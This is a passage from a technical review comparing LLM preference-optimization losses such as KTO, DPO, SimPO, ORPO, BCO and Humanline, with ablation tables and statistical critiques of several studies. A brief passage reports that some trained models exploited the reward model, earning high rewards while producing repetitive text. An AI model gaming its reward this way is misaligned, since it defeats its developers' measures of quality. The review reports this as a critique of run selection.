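This is SimPO's loss without a target margin and with a β that varies between pairs. Yet after one pass through their data, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.91% and SimPO reached 47.96%. The starting model was already at 22.92%, so ORPO brought no gain. The 25-point gap does not isolate the effect of the log-odds, because ORPO also has an SFT term and no target margin, and its effective β in this example is 2.5, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 10 for SimPO in their tuned run. Meng and colleagues removed one difference by starting ORPO from an SFT model, which improved its results, but they kept the SFT term in the loss.

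## KTO and the prospect-theory family

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew on behavioural economics, whereas the families discussed so far take their components from statistics or the RLHF objective. They argue that DPO works partly because its loss resembles the way people judge gains and losses. They used a standard model of that judgement to design Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that needs only single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

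The model is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices between uncertain sums of money. An example comes from Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh's *Humanline* (2025). A gamble that wins $100 four times out of five and otherwise loses $100 is worth $60 on average, yet most people would accept far less than $60 to avoid playing. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which measures an outcome z against a reference point z₀:

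v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An α below 1 means each further dollar counts for slightly less, and a λ above 1 means losses weigh more than equal gains. Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues left that part out because users never see a model's full distribution of responses.

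### What counts as a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues treat a response's score as the outcome. The score s(x, y) is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), multiplied if desired by a fixed factor such as β. The reference point is the average score of responses drawn from some distribution Q. A loss is a human-aware loss (HALO) if it can take the form

average of a(x, y) · v( s(x, y) − average score under Q ) + a constant

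where v never decreases and a is never zero. The choice of a, v and the constant may depend on the data but not on the trained model or the reference policy. Q may depend on either policy. DPO qualifies if Q always returns the rejected response, v is log σ and a is −1. The clipped loss used in PPO also qualifies.

This definition is much wider than prospect theory, since v need not be curved or treat losses differently from gains. The argument that DPO qualifies also applies to the hinge, exponential and Savage losses, because none of them rises as the margin grows. Even IPO qualifies if each pair counts as two data points, with each response serving once as the other's reference point. The squared loss then splits into one part that only falls as the margin grows and another that only rises.

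The definition rules out any loss that still varies with the model when the trained model and the reference policy are identical. All scores are then zero, so a HALO must be constant. SimPO and the original SLiC fail this test. Whether a loss counts as a HALO therefore depends hardly at all on psychology and mostly on whether the loss measures responses against a reference policy.

### The KTO loss and its reference point

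KTO replaces the power curve, which caused numerical instability, with the logistic function. With u = β(s − z₀), the loss on one response is

λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) if it is desirable, and λ_U · σ(u) if it is undesirable

The weights λ_D and λ_U take the place of λ, and both are 1 by default. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner.

The ideal z₀ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average score of the model's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the batch:

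1. Pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response.
2. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched response and average the results.
3. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.

Every example in the batch shares this estimate, and no gradient flows through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because the matched ones were often picked for being very good or very bad, which makes their scores unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. If the reference policy has already trained on the desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero and developers can skip it.

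The reference point z₀ is meant to stop the model from reducing the loss by raising scores indiscriminately, since that also raises the KL divergence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works through the case of a yes-or-no classifier with a reference probability of one half. If p is the classifier's probability for the correct answer, the score s minus z₀ equals (1 − p) times the log-odds of p. This difference peaks at about 0.28 when p is 0.78 and shrinks to 0.05 at p = 0.99. A single long text hardly affects the KL divergence, so its score can move much further from z₀.

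### One response at three stages

The size of a response's update is proportional to λβ · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is largest at u = 0 and shrinks as u moves away from 0 in either direction. The table compares KTO's weight, without the factors λ and β, with the weight under the logistic loss −log σ(u). It uses β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and a desirable response with a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy.

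| Log-probability under the trained model | Score s | u | KTO weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −145 | −45 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −95 | 5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| −45 | 55 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both losses have a gradient near zero once the response is very likely. They differ in the top row, where the model assigns very low probability to a response labeled good. The logistic loss gives that example nearly full weight, while KTO gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO's low weight helps if the label is wrong but can cause underfitting if the example is merely hard.

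The reference point has a much smaller effect here. Setting z₀ to 0 instead of 5 changes the middle weight from 0.250 to 0.235. The reference point has no effect at the start of training, because every score is zero. On paired data with equal λ, KTO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's.

### Two explanations with different predictions

If these loss functions work because they reflect human judgement, then the reference point, the curvature and the asymmetry between gains and losses should all affect quality. Giving undesirable responses more weight than desirable ones should also work better, since people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

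A simpler explanation is that training benefits when updates shrink for extreme examples. This would also make curvature matter, but it would not require the curve or the weights to resemble those of people. The median human value function flattens very little. With α = 0.88, its slope 50 units from the reference point is still 76% of its slope at 5 units, while KTO's weight at β = 0.1 falls to 3% of its value at 5 units. An experiment in which the logistic curve beats a straight line is therefore evidence for strong flattening, which the median human value function does not have.

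### Losses inside and outside the family

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being a HALO matters by comparing two HALOs with two other methods. The HALOs were DPO and an offline version of PPO with a fixed dataset and rewards of +1 and −1. The other methods were SLiC and conditional SFT, which trains on responses marked as good or bad and then prompts with the good marker. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the SFT targets.

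The HALOs did at least as well as the other methods at every model size, but their lead was statistically significant only for Llama-13B and Llama-30B. Only the HALO-trained versions of those two models won at least half of their comparisons. At 7 billion parameters and below, no method improved much on SFT alone. Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did much worse.

This comparison can't show that the value function caused the lead. SLiC's hinge would be a HALO if its margin included the reference policy. In Tang and colleagues' summarization sweep, such a hinge reached about the same peak win rate as DPO's logistic loss. The SLiC tested here had no reference policy in its margin and added an SFT term, so either difference could explain its lower scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that both groups are too diverse for a firm answer.

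### Removing the reference point and changing the curve

The ablations within KTO are more informative. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and trained each version for one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The average covers six benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not corrected for length.

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
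|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO with logistic loss, −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| KTO without a reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |

Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points and the BBH score by 3.6. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. If so, 4.0 points is eight problems, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The evidence that the reference point helps is therefore weak.

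The curve had a larger effect. Switching to the logistic loss lowered KTO's average by 3.5 points, nearly all of its 3.8-point lead over DPO. This version still has a reference point and still learns from single responses, but it no longer ignores desirable responses with very low scores or undesirable ones with very high scores. KTO's lead therefore seems to come from ignoring these badly scored examples. However, DPO barely improved on the starting model, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

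The straight-line value function did badly on BBH, but not on the other benchmarks. Its updates never shrink, and neither do those of the unweighted DPO loss, which produced degenerate text in an early test by Rafailov and colleagues. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) also found, in image generators, that an S-shaped logistic curve worked better than a concave or convex one. Of these three curves, only the S-shaped one has updates that shrink at both ends, so this result supports both explanations too.

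KTO without a reference policy scored 2.7 points above DPO on average, although DPO is a HALO and the HALO family is based on a reference policy. This version of KTO was also more sensitive to λ_D.

### Gains count for more than losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues next varied λ_D and β, with λ_U fixed at 1. The default is λ_D = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Change from the default | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | BBH |
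|---|---|---|---|
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| None | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 |

At λ_D = 0.5, undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones, close to the human loss-aversion ratio of 2.25. That setting gave by far the lowest BBH score, while equal weights were best on both GSM8K and BBH. For general use, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on undesirable responses. If so, the best ratio depends on the task rather than on human loss aversion.

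KTO's weights also do not reproduce loss aversion exactly. In prospect theory, λ applies whenever an outcome falls below the reference point, but in KTO a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even when its score is below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this mismatch and leave a closer version to future work.

The β results make the exact shape of the curve look less important. At β = 0.01, a response 50 units from the reference point still has 94% of the maximum weight, so KTO is nearly a straight line over that range, yet it scored 54.0 on GSM8K. If most responses stayed within that range, limiting the most extreme updates may have been enough to avoid the straight line's failure.

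### KTO and DPO on the same pairs

A preference pair becomes KTO data when its chosen response is labelled desirable and its rejected response undesirable. In experiments on Pythia and Llama models, KTO after SFT was competitive with DPO after SFT at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7B and 30B. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

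On Mistral-7B with the OpenAssistant dataset, GPT-4 preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's own 65.2% of the time and DPO's 60.0% of the time. Human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each method, preferred KTO's responses 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time. When KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, its win rate was still 63.1%. On Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate.

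Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest noise as one explanation and support it with a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A to B, but the reference policy favours B by 100 to 1. With β = 0.1, DPO's best policy multiplies A's relative odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it still favours B by 1.7 to 1. KTO with equal weights moves the model towards A at every update. However, DPO also moves towards A at first, so the theorem compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. If z₀ stays fixed, KTO's loss has no minimum here, and further training keeps moving the model towards A. KTO therefore does not preserve the proportions of human preferences either.

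Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. It trailed DPO in Sun and colleagues' experiments, especially at 70B parameters. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain on the Anthropic-HH dataset, although the abstract describes the paper's own method as on par with both DPO and KTO. KTO may have been undertrained in this comparison, because Jung, Han and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters throughout, and Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate.

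### A reference point without psychology

Jung and colleagues propose BCO, which trains on desirable and undesirable responses with the ordinary logistic loss and its own reference point, halfway between the average scaled scores of the two groups. They prove that this loss is always at least as large as DPO's, and choose the reference point to narrow the difference.

The link to DPO is even closer if the reference point for each pair is the midpoint of its two scaled scores. The scores then lie βρ/2 above and below it, and the total loss is −2 log σ(βρ/2), twice the DPO loss with half the β.

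On paired data, Jung and colleagues tested StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B with and without this shift. Without it, the logistic loss did worse than DPO. Adding it improved both models on both datasets, and two of the four model-dataset combinations then beat DPO. This is better evidence for a reference point than KTO's own ablation, but the shift comes from the algebra of DPO, without any assumption about how people perceive outcomes.

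More recent work still uses these components. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes BCO's shift as a way to preserve informative gradients across examples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO for code and keeps its reference point, logistic curve and two weights. This reuse shows that the design is convenient but does not test the theory behind it.

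### Humanline and the perception of probability

Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on KTO, return to the part of prospect theory that KTO omitted. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training data should match what people believe a model can produce, and that fresh samples from the model come closer to this than a fixed dataset. Their *Humanline* method makes two changes to any loss with a reference policy:

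- **Syncing** copies the trained model into the reference policy every k steps, just before the next update. With k = 1, the reference policy is always one update behind.
- **Clipping** limits each token's probability ratio π/π_ref to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it. Tokens outside that range contribute no gradient.

They tested both changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. All methods used the same fixed dataset of pairs or similar amounts of fresh data. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

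| Loss | Fixed data | Fixed data with Humanline | Fresh samples | Fresh samples with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |

KTO matched DPO to within 0.67 points when both were trained on the same fixed pairs. With Humanline, all three losses matched the results of training on fresh samples. KTO's gain came mostly from shorter answers, since its win rate without length correction rose only from 14.13% to 14.70%. On another dataset, with answers from Gemma-2-9B, the uncorrected rate rose by five points. The source of the answers also mattered for Gemma-2-27B. Humanline DPO reached 67.45% with the Gemma answers, slightly above the 66.49% from fresh samples, but only 56.27% with answers from Llama.

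Syncing produced most of the improvement, which the earlier explanation of KTO does not easily account for. With k = 1, a score measures only what the latest update changed, so most scores probably stay near zero. KTO's curve is almost straight there and its reference point is close to zero, so neither the curvature nor the reference point should have much effect. Yet KTO's length-controlled win rate rose by 4.8 points. The runs also used λ_D = 1.1, which again favours gains over losses.

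Clipping is also only loosely linked to human perception. Liu and colleagues show that rejecting tokens at random, with a threshold drawn from a Beta distribution, mimics the human distortion. The distribution's first parameter, a constant between 0 and 1, describes the distortion, and its second is 1. To turn random rejection into fixed limits, they let both parameters grow without bound. This makes clipping a special case of their generalized sampler, but it no longer corresponds to any distortion that prospect theory allows.

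Humanline also helped where no human judged the output. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, with rewards for correctness and formatting, normally required fresh samples at every step. Humanline GRPO reached the same 59.3% accuracy on the MATH500 test while sampling 64 times less often. Syncing at every step made training collapse, but syncing every 12 to 24 steps worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the reasoning is written in human language. A simpler explanation is that a recent reference policy and limits on extreme updates make old data safer to reuse, whatever the source of the reward.

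## Many variants under one training recipe

Most of the ablations so far vary parts of one or two losses. Others fix the model, data and optimizer, then run many published losses through the same code. Li (2026) did this with DPO and 19 variants in the March preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. None of the variants significantly beat DPO, and Li concluded that new loss functions bring negligible returns. The strength of that conclusion depends on how small a difference the study could detect and whether each variant ran with sensible settings.

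### Twenty losses on a small model

Li started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen 2.5 and built preference pairs from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The score was the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that the trained model got right. Li trained the model five times with each loss, using different random seeds and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, then compared each variant with DPO by Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two sets of scores vary equally. Across 19 tests, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so Li divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction) and required p to be below 0.0026.

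The table gives about half of the results, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
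| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.169 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li ranks developers' choices by their effect on accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for training on fresh samples instead of fixed data, and 1 for the loss function.

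The near-tie between the hinge and logistic losses fits the earlier sweeps, but it may partly reflect short runs. Li describes three epochs of 400 micro-batches, with eight micro-batches per update. If each micro-batch held one prompt, a run made only about 150 updates, so many margins may have stayed in the range where the two outer functions give pairs similar weights.

### The smallest lead that would count

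Li doesn't state how large a lead had to be to pass the corrected threshold. The following calculation is not in the preprint, but it uses only the published figures. Take a variant whose runs vary as much as DPO's, with a standard deviation of 2.27:

1. The difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 2.27 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 1.44 points.
2. With eight degrees of freedom, p falls below 0.0026 only when the difference exceeds 4.30 standard errors.
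3. The variant therefore has to lead by 4.30 × 1.44, or about 6.2 points.

A variant that was truly 6.2 points better would have a large enough measured lead to pass in only about half of studies. To pass in 80% of them, it would have to be about 8 points better.

Li claims 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, for differences of 1 point. Li equates 1 point with 0.8 standard deviations, which would require a standard deviation of 1.25 points. Even with that standard deviation, five runs per loss give about 20% power at the uncorrected 5% threshold, and 80% power takes 26 runs per loss. With DPO's actual spread and the corrected threshold, the chance of detecting a 1-point lead is below 1%, and 80% power would take roughly 150 runs per loss.

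ORPO led DPO by 4.12 points, but it would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as different. ORPO's runs varied much less than DPO's, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the five DPO runs, and Welch's test uses a larger multiple of the standard error to allow for this. At the corrected level, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point deficit to a 10-point lead, so they neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for ORPO. AlphaPO also did not count as different, even though it trailed by 8 points.

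The result also depends on the choice of correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. With the limit on that share set at 5%, SimPO is again the only method significantly different from DPO. At 10%, ORPO and DPOP are significantly better than DPO, and SimPO and AlphaPO are significantly worse.

Testing each variant only against DPO also ignores most of the evidence on whether the variants differ from one another. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the 18 remaining averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 losses were equally good, variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1, and the probability of one as large as 2.4 would be below 0.001 by an F-test. If the published numbers are right, the choice of loss probably affects accuracy by a couple of points, although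 the study was too small to determine which variants beat DPO.

### A possible pattern among the leaders

Li groups the variants by the kind of change they make to DPO and finds that no group does consistently well. Grouping them by whether the loss has a term that helps keep the chosen response's probability up looks more promising. ORPO and CPO (a logistic loss on plain log-probabilities, with no reference policy) both include an SFT term, and DPOP penalizes drops in the chosen response's probability. These three losses came first, second and sixth. SimPO and AlphaPO, which have neither a reference policy nor an SFT term, came last.

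SFT was the best fixed-data method at this size, scoring 54.36% in a later set of runs, so ORPO may have gained from resembling SFT. The comparison is inexact because Li's SFT runs used GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference losses used answers the model had generated.

GSM8K scores from Meng and colleagues point the same way. They trained on general chat data, which often damaged mathematical ability, and tuned every method. ORPO scored higher than DPO on three of their four models:

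| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3 Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 |

Meng and colleagues also attribute ORPO's results on mathematics to its SFT term. This grouping was chosen after Li's results were known, so it is a hypothesis for a new experiment to test. Zhao and colleagues found that adding an SFT term lowered the win rate in chat, which suggests that any benefit could be specific to mathematics.

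### Seeds that did not change the data order

The standard deviations in Li's study are hard to interpret. The training code used the PyTorch software library, whose data-shuffling component uses a seed of 0 unless the program passes it another, and Li's code did not. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order and made identical updates. In a separate comparison of eight algorithms, DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

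Li later found and corrected the fault, then retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.08%, and SimPO fell from 43.44% to 38.67%. For both methods, all three new runs scored below the original. A single data order had thus shifted the results by 2 to 5 points, more than the 1 point that Li attributes to the loss function.

The 20-variant comparison still contains the fault. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses across all five seeds, but doesn't name them. Yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.60. Identical models should give identical answers under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Either the models differed despite their identical losses, or the evaluation itself varied. In both cases, the standard deviations don't measure the variation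 across five independent training runs.

The correction also affects the power calculation. After it, DPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.75 by the usual sample formula. (Li reports 0.61, which comes from dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less than that.) If 0.75 is typical, five runs per loss would be enough to detect a lead of about 2 points, and ORPO's 4 points would be well above that. But three runs are too few to establish that the true standard deviation is 0.75 rather than 2.27.

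IPO did better than DPO both before and after the correction. In the retrained runs it averaged 52.24%, and its worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. This lead does not show that the squared shape is better, because both losses used β = 0.1, and the same β holds the model to the reference policy with different strength under each loss.

### SimPO with someone else's β

Li writes that each of the 20 variants used its published default settings. The preprint lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5 in the original SimPO experiments, and they recommend that range for all their models. Li's β of 0.1 is a common default for DPO.

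SimPO's score is already small because it is averaged over tokens. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 shrinks it further, so the target margin γ dominates the loss. To reach the target, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by γ/β. This gap is between 0.12 and 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' settings but 5 in Li's, which requires tokens in the chosen response to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as those in the rejected one. If the chosen response averages −0.5 per token, the rejected one would have to average −5.5, which is close to what gibberish would score.

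The table shows what this does to a pair's gradient weight, leaving out the constant factor β.

| Settings | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li: β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral Base: β = 2, γ = 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral Instruct: β = 2.5, γ = 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

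With the original settings, a pair loses most of its weight once the model has learned it, but with Li's settings the weight barely changes. The loss is then almost a straight line, and training keeps optimizing every pair, as it does under the unweighted DPO loss that can lead to degenerate text. SimPO also has no reference policy to limit how far the model drifts. Its 11.5-point deficit, the only significant result among the 19 comparisons, is therefore evidence against Li's settings but only weak evidence about SimPO as published.

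The preprint gives specific settings for only four of the 20 losses, so readers cannot check most of the other defaults against it. It is also unclear which loss some of the names refer to. The list includes GPO, a whole family of losses, without naming an outer function. It describes EXO as an exponentiated-gradient method, although the name usually stands for exact preference optimization.

Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion because so many variants failed to win. But untuned settings can be expected to hide gains, especially for the variants furthest from a good setting. Experiments with tuning give the conclusion mixed support. Tang and colleagues swept β and found similar peaks for six outer functions. Meng and colleagues searched settings for every method, and RRHF, SLiC, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO all had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO on all four of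 their models. SimPO, however, beat DPO on all four, which conflicts with Li's result for SimPO, the one variant Li found significantly different.

### Rankings at 7B and on other tests

Li also used five methods to train Qwen 2.5 7B, and SimPO moved from last place to first. These runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. GSM8K is usually scored by strict match, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. A more lenient rule, flexible extraction, looks for a number elsewhere in the text.

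| Method, 7B model | Strict match | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |

Under flexible extraction, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal, and suggests that training without a reference policy makes a model better at formatting. The differences are also uncertain. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict extraction is 26 problems out of 1,319, or about 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Because of the seeding fault, the two runs per method behind the main 7B scores were copies of each other.

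Li attributes the reversal to model size rather than LoRA, because switching between LoRA and full training made little difference on the 3B model. But the 3B model is a poor test of this. Before training, it scored 62.9% under flexible extraction and 10.7% under strict match. Full training with SFT raised the strict score to about 18% but lowered the flexible score to 44%, so even whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. Two of the corrected 3B runs, DPO at 16.45% and SimPO at 6.90%, also scored exactly the same as before the correction, which would be surprising if the data order had changed.

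LoRA may have helped SimPO at 7B, because a loss whose updates never fade should do less harm when the training method limits how far the model can move. Separating the effect of LoRA from that of model size would require full training at 7B, which Li's hardware could not support, or LoRA runs at 1.5B, which it probably could.

On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the scores of five methods on the 1.5B model ranged from 26.50% to 27.04%. The order of the methods is uninformative, because a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, larger than the whole 0.54-point range. Li nevertheless treats the order as another reversal, with SimPO rising from last to second. The similar scores also do not show that the losses are interchangeable for harder mathematics, because every model had trained only on GSM8K problems. The training may have had no effect on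 MATH performance, but Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model to compare against. On three tests of general reasoning, where a baseline is available, all the trained 1.5B models stayed within 0.3 points of it.

### A sweep for each algorithm

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, addressed the problem of defaults by giving every algorithm the same search budget. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one setting specific to that algorithm. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

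A 7B Gemma model compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. The table lists win rates in percent for the seven preference losses and three of the reinforcement-learning methods. DRO (direct reward optimization) learns from a reward for each response instead of from pairs of responses. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm that makes high-reward responses more likely, and the baseline reduces the noise in its updates.

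| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

These gaps are far larger than 1 point. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two win rates has one of about 5. A lead of 2 or 3 points could therefore be noise, but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap between DPO and IPO. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 4.

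DPO and IPO tied on summaries, as they did in Tang and colleagues' sweep. The gap on the other task can't be attributed to the outer function, because Spangher and colleagues state that their DPO collected new preferences during training but don't say whether their IPO did. Their β also differs from the usual one. They describe it as a regularization weight, and β = 0 was DPO's best setting on both summarization tasks. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 multiplies every margin by zero, so the loss is constant and the model learns nothing.

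The way they picked the best runs may also have hurt some algorithms. They first filtered runs by the reward model's score and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. A run that exploits the reward model can pass such a filter and then lose in the judge's evaluation. Some models earned high rewards while producing repetitive text, and one answered a prompt by repeating a single word fragment.

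A sweep of this size could have shown how much of the variation comes from the algorithm and how much from tuning, but Spangher and colleagues publish only the best settings and results for each algorithm, with no spread across settings or seeds. They report that the best runs tended to use the lowest learning rates. For DPO, the best rate on every task was 10⁻⁷, the bottom of the range they describe, so a lower rate might have done better.

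### One β, three starting points

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, using β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all four. They compared three starting points: an SFT model, the pretrained model without SFT, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. All runs used UltraFeedback, and the evaluation covered 13 benchmarks. They published the study at a student workshop in 2025 and report no repeated runs.

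They conclude that KTO consistently beats the other losses. KTO did lead on GSM8K from two of the three starting points, but on MT-Bench with the instruction-tuned model it tied with DPO at 7.51, behind IPO at 7.60. A misprint also makes DPO look weaker than it was. The table of seven reasoning tests for the SFT starting point gives DPO's average as 65.64, the lowest of all and below SFT's 66.09. DPO's seven scores average 68.29, second only to KTO's 68.83. The printed number matches DPO's average on two question-answering tests in another table.

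The rankings carry over little between these results and the other studies. Each entry is a loss's score minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Measure | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B, 20-variant study | GSM8K | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Li, 7B with LoRA | GSM8K | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, from SFT model | GSM8K | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, from pretrained model | GSM8K | −16.2 | +6.1 |
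| Saeidi and colleagues, from instruction-tuned model | GSM8K | +4.5 | +4.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral Base | GSM8K | +5.4 | +16.8 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3 Base | GSM8K | −16.0 | +0.3 |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | Win rate | 0 | −12 |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate | −18 | −10 |

The entries range from −18 to +17, and both losses have gains and deficits. If switching losses had a stable effect of about 1 point, the entries would cluster near zero. The effect of a loss may depend on the model and data, or the settings and chance differences between runs may obscure it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated, tuned runs of the same losses on several models.

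Two DPO experiments give a rough idea of how much the settings matter. Saeidi et al. and Meng et al. each trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback for one epoch. Their starting models had similar GSM8K scores, 26.8% and 28.1% respectively, but after training the scores were 30.6% and 21.8%. That 8.8-point difference, with the same loss, is larger than the 6.8 points between the best and worst of the four losses Saeidi et al. tested from this starting point. Their batch sizes were 8 and 128 respectively, and other settings may have differed too.

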